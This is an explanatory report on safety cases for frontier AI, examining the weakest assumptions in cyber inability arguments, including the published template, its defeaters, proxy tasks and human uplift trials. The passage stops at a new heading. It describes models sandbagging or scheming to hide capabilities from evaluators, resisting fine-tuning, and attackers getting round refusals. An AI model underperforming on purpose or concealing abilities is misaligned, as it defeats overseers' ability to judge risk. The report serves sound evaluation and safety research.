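# Uncertainty in AI safety cases: the weakest assumptions behind cyber inability claims, and how to report confidence in them

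## What is a safety case, and what does an inability argument claim?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have had to write them for decades. Since about 2024, researchers and some AI developers have tried to apply the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The simplest safety case for such a model is an inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it is not capable of causing the harm, even without safeguards. For cyberattacks, the developer argues roughly that the model does badly on a range of hacking tasks, so an attacker would gain little from having it. That conclusion depends on several assumptions that the test scores alone cannot support.

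### The four parts and where they come from

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's illustrative sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that, if all true, imply that the system meets the objective. Evidence (test results, expert consultations, reports from outside testers) supports the claims. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model online, and the developer leaves a safety margin, which is a deliberate gap between the measured capability and the level judged dangerous. This margin allows for a year of expected gains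 from better prompts and surrounding software, plus some further training. Once the model has used up the margin, the developer must write a new case.

A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe. Good test results are therefore not a safety case until someone explains why they are enough. The objective can be stated in words instead of as a number. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) drafted a cyber inability argument for developers to adapt, with the objective "no unacceptable cyber risk". They thought that nobody could yet rigorously connect test scores to a numerical level of risk.

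Safety cases come from British industrial regulation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year requires every nuclear plant to hold a licence, and an adequate safety case is one of the standard licence conditions (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*). Accidents led other industries to adopt the method. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974, and a chemical disaster struck Seveso in Italy two years later. In response, British rules of 1984 required manufacturers to write their own assessment of what could go wrong on their sites. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 men in 1988. The method later spread to railways, aerospace, defence and autonomous vehicles.

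Wilkinson thought the main benefit of a safety case came from preparing it, more than from the finished document. While writing its case, one offshore operator found long stretches of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing this. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little hard evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, although practitioners mostly consider the method effective. They also report the criticism that a safety case can give a false sense of assurance.

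Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. Their complaint about AI safety cases is that developers tend to test a finished model, find nothing alarming and call it safe to deploy. This complaint applies more strongly to inability arguments than to most others, because nearly everything in them comes from such tests.

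### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case usually sets out its reasoning in a diagram. Goemans and colleagues use a notation with three main elements: claims, which are statements about the world; evidence, which supports them; and arguments, which explain how the evidence connects to the claims. Goal structuring notation, developed at the University of York in the 1990s, does the same job with more symbols. Claims near the top of the diagram are broad, such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", and nobody can test them directly. The writer therefore works downwards, either splitting a claim into parts or replacing it with a claim about something similar that evaluators can test.

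An inability argument depends mostly on substitution. A small example from Goemans and colleagues illustrates how it works. A vulnerability here is a flaw in software that an attacker could use.

1. The model failed a suite of vulnerability-finding tasks.
2. The suite and the test conditions are representative of finding vulnerabilities in the real world.
3. Therefore the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities.

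Line 2 is a side-claim, an assumption that must hold for line 3 to follow from line 1. Test results have no bearing on line 2, however many times evaluators run the suite, so it needs separate evidence, for instance from experts or from experiments with people of known skill.

"Representative" can also be read in two ways. Goemans and colleagues describe good test tasks in one place as those where performance correlates with the real capability, and in another as those where failure implies that the danger is absent. The argument needs the second, stricter reading, because a correlation allows exceptions. A model could fail the suite and still find real vulnerabilities, which is the possibility a safety case is meant to rule out.

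A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in the case may fail. One defeater for line 2 is that evaluators under commercial pressure may have chosen tasks on which the model does badly. Once an author has written a defeater down, a reviewer can ask what the developer did about it. Doubts that remain after investigation are called residual doubts, and the developer must accept them openly if it deploys the system.

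### Inability and the other ways to argue for safety

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments into four types. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any setting where it might realistically end up, including an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be dangerous if left alone, and relies on measures such as monitoring to stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause a catastrophe but claims that it will reliably behave as intended. A deference argument, which is meant for much more powerful future systems, relies on the judgment of AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts.

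The difference matters most when protections fail. If someone steals a model and runs it without monitoring, or finds a way round its refusals, a control or trustworthiness argument may no longer hold. An inability argument still holds because it doesn't depend on those protections. Goemans and colleagues call it the simplest and best understood of the arguments, and it suited the models of its time. *Safety cases at AISI*, a 2024 research plan from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates frontier models, accepts arguments from capability tests as sufficient for the models that existed then on risks such as irreversible loss of human control. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move on to control arguments, and then to trustworthiness arguments, as models grew stronger.

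Developers try to decide in advance how much capability is too much. They set capability thresholds, the levels at which a developer's safety framework (its standing policy on severe risks) requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's top cyber threshold is called Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a goal. Some frontier models had passed this threshold by late 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model Astra there in September, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported the same rating for a second model in November. Inability claims about cyberattacks now concern weaker models, higher thresholds and narrower harms.

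Clymer and colleagues also set out what any inability argument has to establish, whatever the harm. A red team, people who play the part of the attacker, works out how someone could cause the harm with an unrestricted model. It designs tasks such that a model unable to do them could not carry out those strategies. The model then fails the tasks, even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the work. Three further conditions have to hold:

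- fine-tuning reliably brings out the capability if the model has it;
- the model will stay incapable for as long as it is deployed, even as it learns or people modify it;
- the red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking up strategies.

Evaluators cannot test a model by having it attack a real power grid, so the tasks in this scheme are proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real capability. In cybersecurity, a common proxy is a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, in which evaluators hide a string of characters in a target system and the model succeeds only if it recovers the string. Software can score thousands of these attempts automatically. Evaluators can test attacks of many steps in a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network, and Goemans and colleagues note that hidden strings usually work for scoring these tests too.

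Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators may improve the prompts, add tools such as a web browser, allow larger budgets, fine-tune the model, or build software around it (often called scaffolding) that lets it act over many steps.

When a threat involves a person working with the model, the relevant measure is uplift, the improvement in what the person can do with the model's help. In their main example, Goemans and colleagues require that the model not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or above. Experiments with human participants test this most directly, but they are expensive, and it is hard to recruit people who resemble real attackers in skill and determination. Tests in which the model works alone are cheaper, and they cover a different danger, which is that a technically skilled attacker could build an agent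 on top of the model that achieves more than the attacker would by chatting with it.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

One successful run shows that a model can do a task, but no finite test can show that it cannot, because evaluators would have to rule out every prompt, tool, budget and bit of extra training that an attacker might try. A run may fail because the model lacks the ability, which is the only explanation that helps the safety case. It may also fail because the evaluators gave the model a poor prompt or too few tools, because a fault in the test software blocked a correct solution, by chance, or because the model was sandbagging, that is, deliberately underperforming. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model could do with better elicitation, and evaluators cannot work out its size from the score.

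Successes need some checking too. The answer may have been in the model's training data. OpenAI had this worry about a public benchmark of exploits for known vulnerabilities, on which Astra scored 100%, so it built a second set from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Solving a CTF also proves only that the model can solve that CTF, so inferring that it could carry out a real attack needs a separate side-claim. But reading too much into a success only makes a developer overcautious, while reading too much into a failure may lead it to release a dangerous model.

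A good account of how hard the evaluators tried can make a failure informative. The AI Security Institute says that trusting negative evidence requires a positive argument that the search was reliable, for example that the red team was capable and had good reason to succeed. Clymer and colleagues consider the best single test to be supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on worked demonstrations of the task. If the model still fails, they count this as strong evidence of inability, at least for the strategies in the demonstrations. They give less weight to a failure after reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own attempts. They also admit that a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for any task, so the developer has to argue that whatever the team missed would not make the model dangerous.

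The developer bears the burden of proof, which makes this harder. In August 2026, OpenAI said that, based on preliminary evaluations, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had not yet concluded that the model had the capability, but it could already no longer make an inability argument at that threshold.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Doubts about an inability claim come in kinds that need different remedies, and a single test score can hide this.

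One source of uncertainty is chance variation between runs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task in one attempt and fail it in the next. A model that has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail five independent attempts in a row about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). More runs reduce this uncertainty by an amount that can be calculated with statistics.

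Running a test more times doesn't reduce doubt about whether it measures the right thing. If the tasks differ from real attacks in some way that matters, or if the elicitation was weak, repetition only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong thing. A developer who reports no successes in 500 attempts has dealt with most of the chance variation under those test conditions, but may not have reduced this other doubt at all. Reducing it takes different evidence, such as comparison with skilled humans, better elicitation or outside review. Confidence, in the sense of how well supported a judgement is, is also different from the likelihood of the event. Two developers might both put the chance of serious harm at 1%, one after an afternoon of testing and the other after months, and a reader would be right to treat the two figures differently.

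The future is also uncertain. Even a test that measures today's capability perfectly may go out of date, because new tools, prompts, agent software or fine-tuning can make a released model more capable. These gains are called post-deployment enhancements. Attackers and their targets change too. A developer can leave a safety margin, watch for signs of change and revise the case when they appear, but this works only while the developer can still act. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively take an open-source model offline once others have copied it, so its safety case has to account for changes further into the future from the start.

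## How does the published cyber inability argument work, and what does it leave unsupported?

Goemans and colleagues published their template in November 2024. It was a joint project of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The template uses a hypothetical model, so there are no real test scores to dispute, but readers can check whether the conclusion would follow if every test came out as the developer hopes.

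### From the top claim down to a test score

A complete safety case would claim that the system is safe overall and then address each kind of risk, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Goemans and colleagues develop only the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, though they note that several risks, each acceptable alone, might add up to an unacceptable one.

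The template divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use well-understood techniques that attackers already employ, and novel ones, which would use currently unknown methods that depend on speculative AI capabilities. Only the argument about conventional attacks is broken down into claims that tests can support. To break it down, the developer writes risk models, each combining a threat actor, a way of causing harm and a target. The template has seven grades of threat actor, from a non-technical novice to a well-resourced nation state that might spend between $10 million and $1 billion on one operation. Ways of causing harm include spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to their victims), malware, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Targets range from soft ones to hardened critical national infrastructure, such as energy, water and health systems.

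The branch developed in detail concerns a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. This person, who might be a data analyst or an engineer, has little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to work. The next level up is the cybersecurity apprentice, who has the same budget and time but also one to three years of professional experience. In effect, the developer claims that the model cannot make up for the non-expert's lack of experience.

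Read from the bottom up, the argument along this branch runs roughly as follows.

1. The model did not score above the apprentice's level on two suites of CTF tasks, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them.
2. The evaluators drew out the model's abilities at least as well as this attacker could.
3. The ways in which they ran the tests cover the ways in which this attacker could use the model.
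4. The tasks and pass marks are good enough that a low score means no dangerous help with the real attack.
5. So the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level against critical infrastructure.
6. This attack is among the easiest that would be unacceptable, so if the model cannot enable it, harder attacks are unlikely to be a concern.
7. So the model gives no dangerous uplift in conventional attacks.
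8. Monitoring and an emergency plan deal with novel attacks.
9. So the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

Only line 1 is a test result. To set the pass marks in line 4, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only an internet search. Experiments would be the best source, but volunteers are imperfect stand-ins for attackers, so the developer may also ask experts to estimate the scores. Goemans and colleagues concede that an inability case is less credible without reliable data on these scores.

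The test's pass mark is also slightly too lenient. Under the risk model, the AI model must not raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice or above, but the test only requires that it not score higher than an apprentice. An AI model that exactly matches the apprentice would pass the test even though it breaches that limit. A developer who adapts the template should require a score clearly below the apprentice's.

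The template gives three ways to run the tests for line 3: fully automated runs, automated runs with a human overseer, and experiments in which people work with the model. Goemans and colleagues work through the overseen runs. The overseer can add prompts or adjust the agent software, and can vary this help to find the least the model needs to succeed.

How hard the evaluators must try (line 2) depends on the attacker in the risk model. Limited effort may be enough if the attacker is unsophisticated. Otherwise, they should use the best known methods and keep improving prompts, software and fine-tuning until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings little gain. The lower standard looks risky, because an unsophisticated attacker, such as a data analyst, can use good agent software if somebody more skilled has already published it.

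The template narrows the claim further by defining "uplift" as moving an attacker up to a higher grade. A model that let a non-expert attack a hundred targets in the time it used to take to attack one, with no gain in skill, would not count as uplift. Goemans and colleagues recognise this, and leave larger or more frequent attacks, and attacks that a model carries out by itself, to future research.

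### Bare assumptions and eight named doubts

Whenever Goemans and colleagues break a claim into parts, they add a side-claim that the parts cover the whole. For some of these they suggest evidence. Outside threat research can support the choice of risk models, for instance, and expert opinion can support the choice of test set-ups. They leave three as assumptions with no evidence at all:

- conventional and novel attacks together include every attack that matters;
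- the choice of tasks and the pass marks are the only aspects of the proxy tasks that need checking;
- weak effort by the evaluators and sandbagging by the model are the only important reasons why a test might miss a capability.

The template treats the split between conventional and novel attacks as logically complete because the two are opposites. They are opposites in ordinary English, but the template defines conventional attacks as those currently observed and novel attacks as those currently unknown. A technique that researchers have demonstrated but attackers have not yet used fits neither definition. The developer could define "novel" as everything that isn't conventional, but would then have more to monitor.

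The assumption about missed capabilities has a similar gap. Goemans and colleagues define weak effort as falling short of what the attacker could foreseeably achieve. If an attacker later finds a technique that nobody could have foreseen, the test will have missed the capability even though the evaluators were not careless and the model was not sandbagging. A counterexample to the assumption about proxy tasks is harder to find, but this is not very reassuring, because nobody can list what everyone has overlooked. Goemans and colleagues say uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

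They also name eight defeaters, which the table sets out with the mitigation they offer for each.

| Defeater | Mitigation offered |
|---|---|
| Novel attacks may do harm faster than the developer can notice and respond, and monitoring may miss misuse of open-source copies | None; they leave it to the full safety case |
| Developers have strong incentives not to shut down or withdraw a model | None; they leave it to the full safety case |
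| National security secrecy may hide some attack methods, so the risk models may have gaps | Work with government, especially national cybersecurity authorities |
| Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks on which the model does badly | Outside validation of the tasks, or adherence to a task standard |
| Skills interact, so combined scores may not reflect the full range of real-world capability | The same |
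| Evaluators cannot see every enhancement that others have made to similar models | Conservative capability thresholds |
| Sophisticated attackers, especially states, may fine-tune on better data than the evaluators have | Conservative capability thresholds |
| A scheming model, one that hides its abilities on purpose, might resist fine-tuning after a sudden jump in capability | Watch the model family's scaling trend for signs of such jumps; they leave the rest to the full safety case |

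The mitigations vary in quality. Outside validators can catch a biased choice of tasks, but it is less clear what they could do about interacting skills, since they would see the same separate scores. Conservative thresholds help only if they are conservative enough, and the developer can't judge that without some idea of how far the evaluators' methods or data fall short of an attacker's. Both gaps are uncertain because evaluators cannot see what attackers have. A threshold set by guesswork may still be better than none, but it doesn't remove that uncertainty.

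Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, assigned a probability to each of the same eight doubts. They expected more work on a safety case to remove or reduce most of these doubts. They also thought a developer's staff would reason towards the answer they wanted, and recommended appointing outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws.

### Does failing the easiest attacks rule out harder ones?

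No developer can test every combination of attacker, method and target. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask the developer to identify all the unacceptable risk models and test at least the easiest, which need the least sophisticated capabilities. If the AI model cannot enable these, they consider another area of high concern unlikely. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the post that introduced the template, makes the slightly stronger claim that a system incapable of the easiest risky actions is "very likely" incapable of more difficult ones.

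A model's inability to carry out an easy attack implies that it cannot carry out a harder one only if anything that can do the harder attack can also do the easy one. This is often a fair assumption about people, because someone who can break into a hardened power company can usually break into a small firm's website too. The people who rank the risk models will naturally rank them by how hard humans find them, so the inference holds only if AI models acquire capabilities in roughly the order humans do.

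*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) offers a fairly direct comparison of human teams and AI agents on the same hacking challenges. One cryptography challenge was solved by 51% of the human teams and 75% of the agents, and a logic challenge by 44% of the teams and about 92% of the agents. The logic challenge was therefore slightly harder for the humans but easier for the agents. The human success rates differ by only seven points, so this pair of challenges would not prove much alone. But the order also changed between whole categories. Agents did better than humans in every category except reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), where their success rate was about ten points lower.

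Difficulty labels are also unreliable in system administration, which requires skills close to those an attacker needs. In *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026), the designers labelled three tasks hard. One of them, finding the smallest set of subnetworks, was a bottleneck for every model, but capable models solved the other two almost routinely. Some weaker models failed comparison tasks labelled easy. The designers chose the labels themselves rather than measuring human performance, so the labels are limited evidence of how difficult humans would find each task relative to the others.

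Outside security, a model can do well on some tests and very badly on others. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave frontier models visual tasks that three people solved 96% of the time. The best model solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which does well on coding and reasoning tests, solved 3.5%. An evaluator who knew only these results would badly underestimate how well Claude Fable 5 can program.

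Some evidence also supports the inference. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on long computer tasks and sorted the tasks by the time a skilled person would need. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76% were also hard for the agents, compared with 57% of the medium tasks and 44% of those under half an hour. Difficulty for humans therefore tends to predict difficulty for agents, but nearly a quarter of the longest tasks were not hard for the agents and almost half of the shortest were. A safety case would be weakest if an agent failed tasks that are easy for people but could do tasks that are hard for them.

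A developer also could not establish the right order of tasks for models once and reuse it. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the scores of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated only moderately across programming tasks (r = 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra ahead on six.

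The inference is also weak because harder risk models involve more skilled attackers, who need different things from a model. A non-expert needs help with nearly every step and may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. An expert might need only one difficult step done quickly and can discard the bad answers. A model that does only that step well could therefore be valuable to the expert but useless to the non-expert. Tests with non-experts, or pass marks based on them, would not reveal its value to experts.

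If a model fails easy tasks, that is still some evidence that it will fail hard ones, and the evidence is stronger when the failures cover many kinds of skill. But the exceptions are common enough that a developer should test some hard steps directly, in isolation, and report results task by task. The template's suite for finding vulnerabilities already includes tasks from easy to very hard, so an unusual pattern could show up there if readers check the individual results as well as the total score.

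### Leaving novel attacks to monitoring

Goemans and colleagues think it may be impossible to foresee the risk models for attacks that nobody has yet imagined, and so impossible to write tests for them. They propose that the developer watch for such attacks after release. The claim that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" would rest on evidence of adequate monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case when something new appears, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Monitoring would cover the model, its use by others and the wider threat landscape, with help from governments and organisations that share threat intelligence. They add that no language model had led to a novel cyberattack as of 2024, and they consider it speculative whether future models will.

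The evidence here concerns the developer's ability to respond, so this is not really an inability argument, which is supposed to work without that kind of protection. If someone steals the model, the emergency plan is no longer relevant, although the tests on conventional attacks still are. Even when everything works, monitoring finds an attack after it has begun. At best, this supports the claim that novel attacks will do limited harm, which is weaker than the claim that they pose no risk.

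For the weaker claim to hold, the harm must stay within an acceptable limit during the time

T = time to detect + time to revise the case + time to withdraw the model.

Barrett and colleagues filled in this part of the template with details they made up for illustration, and they do not call the resulting argument strong. Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, the developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false, and the whole process takes at most seven days. They then argue that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion of loss in the seven days after its detection, so an AI-enabled one won't cause more than that over seven days either.

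The seven-day response includes the time before detection, whereas the historical figure counts losses only from detection onwards. An attack that ran unnoticed for months could do most of its damage before that count begins. The historical attacks were also not enabled by AI, so applying the figure to AI-enabled attacks requires some reason to expect a similar pace. Barrett and colleagues think the doubt about detection would probably stand, because attackers work hard to stay hidden and sometimes exploit vulnerabilities unnoticed for long periods. They say that if the doubt is significant and the developer can't remove it, the case has failed to establish its top-level claim.

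The emergency plan is also open to doubt. A successful drill shows that the developer can take the model offline, but not that executives would withdraw a profitable model under pressure, knowing the cost. This is the second of the two defeaters for which the template has no mitigation, and testing the model cannot show what executives would decide.

These problems are worse for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot see how those copies are used, so detection takes longer. It also cannot recall them, so the time to withdraw the model has no upper limit, and neither does T. Revising the safety case would correct the document but would not remove the copies. Goemans and colleagues ask for more foresight in such cases, but they left novel attacks to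 monitoring because that foresight may not be possible. The template therefore offers no workable way to support this half of the cyber claim for an open-weight model.

### How much the authors claim for it

Goemans and colleagues call their template a proof of concept. They say it does not guarantee safety and that some of its claims could be false. In their view, developers already infer that a model is safe from its poor test scores without spelling out the steps, and writing the steps down makes the reasoning more rigorous and lets people see where they disagree. They also admit that the template treats each claim as either true or false, though a real developer would be more confident in some claims than in others.

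They chose the qualitative objective, "no unacceptable cyber risk", for similar reasons. Nobody could yet translate test scores into a numerical level of risk, so they considered a qualitative objective more intellectually honest. They also thought that the acceptable level of risk depends on the system's benefits, which is a value judgement for someone else to make. They acknowledge that this objective leaves a great deal of room for interpretation. A reviewer who finds a flaw must decide what "unacceptable" means before judging whether the flaw is large enough to matter.

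The AI Security Institute endorsed the template for systems with low enough capabilities, and said that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach a threshold. Near the threshold, it matters more whether the tests represent real capabilities, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model might be sandbagging. The argument is therefore strongest for models that score well below the threshold, whose safety is least in doubt. A developer whose model is close to the threshold would also need an argument based on safeguards, which the Institute expected would still include some inability claims.

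### The objections of safety engineers

In March 2026, as part of a wider critique of AI safety cases, Feakins and colleagues objected that the template's novel-attack claim goes straight from a broad statement to pieces of evidence, with no argument explaining why monitoring reports and emergency plans would make the claim true. The criticism is fair, and it concerns more than notation. When Barrett and colleagues wrote out a version of the missing argument, it needed assumptions about speed and past losses that the original diagram didn't show, so its readers could not have questioned them.

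More broadly, they say that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the practice, which runs from early development to decommissioning. If so, they argue, the researchers can't cite the record of safety cases in other industries as a reason to use them in AI. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They report that none of the AI safety case work they surveyed, including the template, had been formally peer reviewed.

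British regulation requires whoever is responsible for a risk to reduce it until it is as low as reasonably practicable, which means until further measures would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Inability arguments don't fit this requirement well, because the template lets a developer stop once the model falls below the threshold, even if a cheap safeguard would reduce the risk further.

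Defenders of the template can answer some of this. Goemans and colleagues wrote it for deployment decisions, and said that a full case covering all risks across a system's life did not seem feasible at the time. The Institute's post also said that a full case would have to cover safety culture and staff training. The general method continues after release. Buhl and colleagues had already described industries in which developers begin a safety case before they build the system and update it throughout the system's life. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, suggest that engineers consult an evolving case during development, and that a red team be able to reject it before it reaches the people who decide. That power makes the case less likely to become a formality, though this depends on how independent the red team is.

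These replies show that a developer could use safety cases as the engineers want, but they do not fill the gaps in this one. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. Evidence from development would be especially useful for an inability claim, because it could give a reason to expect the inability that the tests appear to find. Feakins and colleagues mention changes to training that limit a model's knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The equivalent for cyberattacks is less obvious, because much of the dangerous skill is ordinary programming skill, which developers are trying to improve.

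## How well do test tasks stand for real cyberattacks?

To support an inability claim, failing a proxy task has to imply failing at the real attack, so the task can't be harder than the attack in any way that matters. For example, knowing that someone can't swim the Atlantic doesn't tell us whether they can swim the English Channel.

An unrealistic test can still be useful if it is easier than a real attack. If a model fails to break into a simulated network without defenders, that is fairly good evidence of inability, although a model that succeeds there might not get into a company that employs them. Failure is weaker evidence if the test was harder than the usual target, or if the evaluators imposed limits that a real attacker could ignore, such as a small budget.

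### Where tasks and attacks come apart

Many test suites are too narrow. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 70 short tasks, which cover vulnerability research, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. An attacker needs only one way in, and the tasks may not test it. For example, a model could fail all 70 and still be good at talking an employee into opening a file, which requires none of those four skills.

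Another problem is that a model's scores on the separate steps of an attack are a poor guide to its chance of completing the whole attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has an even chance of succeeding at each. If it gets one attempt per step, it will complete the attack about once in four billion tries (0.5³²). If it gets up to five attempts per step, its chance on each step rises to about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵), and its chance of completing the attack rises to about 36%. Both figures assume that attempts are independent, but real agents can learn from a failed attempt or get stuck on one step for the same reason every time.

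Published solutions distort scores too. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public exploit benchmark but 39% on OpenAI's second set, which uses more recent vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorized solutions may not explain the whole gap, since the newer vulnerabilities may be harder.

Published solutions can undermine an inability claim by raising the pass mark. Goemans and colleagues would set that mark by what human apprentices can do with an internet search, which may turn up the solutions. A model tested offline may then fall below a mark that it would have exceeded on fresh tasks. If the pass mark stayed the same, remembered answers would not undermine the claim, because they push the model's score up, and a model that failed despite having seen the answers would have to be weak.

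Evaluators can also choose tasks on which the model does badly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that ten experts at XBOW, an offensive security firm, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They rated the model good or excellent at finding vulnerabilities, but only fair at threat modelling and mediocre at judging the safety of commands. A test suite limited to threat modelling and command safety would have missed the skill at finding vulnerabilities that made the model dangerous.

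This can happen without bad faith. Evaluators tend to replace tasks that models have solved with harder ones, which is sensible for tracking progress. But the newest tests then consist largely of tasks that current models can't do, so a developer who cites only those tests will always have failures to report.

### Comparing models with people

To measure a human baseline, evaluators recruit people of known skill, give them the same tasks as the model, and record how many they solve and how long they take. Skilled people's time is expensive, so samples are often small. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, that drew on 291 tasks and ten security professionals. The study estimated that two leading models of early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert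 about three hours. Ten people are too few to set a pass mark reliably. If the people recruited as "apprentices" are better than most apprentices, the mark will be too high and the model will look safer than it is.

Evaluators often have to estimate how long tasks take humans instead of measuring it. AISI calls these times "inexact predictors" of what models can do, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

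Hacking competitions offer larger samples. In April 2025, Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, compared AI teams with 403 human teams. *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (Help Net Security, 2025) reports that the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges and matched the humans on these one-step problems, but the humans did far better on the final multi-step challenges. The result therefore depended heavily on the choice of challenges. The human teams had also chosen to enter a hacking competition, so they were not representative of the general public.

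To measure uplift, evaluators need an experiment in which some people have the model and others do not. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants at several levels of skill attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Random assignment matters because keener or more skilled people might otherwise have chosen the AI group.

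The trial included three complete attack chains. On the easiest, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them, though the true uplift could still be above zero. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the AI gave them some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Those ratios weren't significant either, and they compare only the people who finished, who may have differed between the groups.

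Two of this trial's conditions differed from what an inability claim requires, and both would make the model look less dangerous if a developer cited the trial as evidence. Participants had eight hours, while the non-expert in the template has several weeks. Half of the participants with AI access also met refusals, which an inability argument can't rely on, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up messages.

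The same team then gave the challenges to AI agents in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They used Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer, with two Claude models available in April 2026. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the human overseer did little except deal with stuck processes. The models were newer and were used differently, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Still, the study of people chatting with a model was a poor guide to what a non-expert could do with an agent a few months later.

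A trial can guard against this by also testing the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared human experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and models alone. If a model does better alone than novices do with it, low uplift may reflect how the novices used it, and a more determined person might get more out of it.

Real attackers also have different incentives and options from volunteers. Criminals may stand to make money, can keep trying over many days, and can switch to an easier target if the first is too difficult. Volunteers have to attempt the challenge they are given and lose little by giving up. Volunteers' interest in hacking may partly offset these differences, since people who sign up for a hacking experiment are probably more interested in it than the average novice.

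It is also unclear which attackers gain most from AI. Novices seemed to gain more in the RAND trial. But IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that AI helped experienced teams considerably in another Hack The Box competition, while less skilled teams did worse with it. The competition had 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only ones, but it was not a randomised trial, so the two results may not conflict. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts for Anthropic to study how attackers use AI, and they also question whether technical sophistication is a good guide to the risk an attacker poses.

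### From single tasks to whole networks

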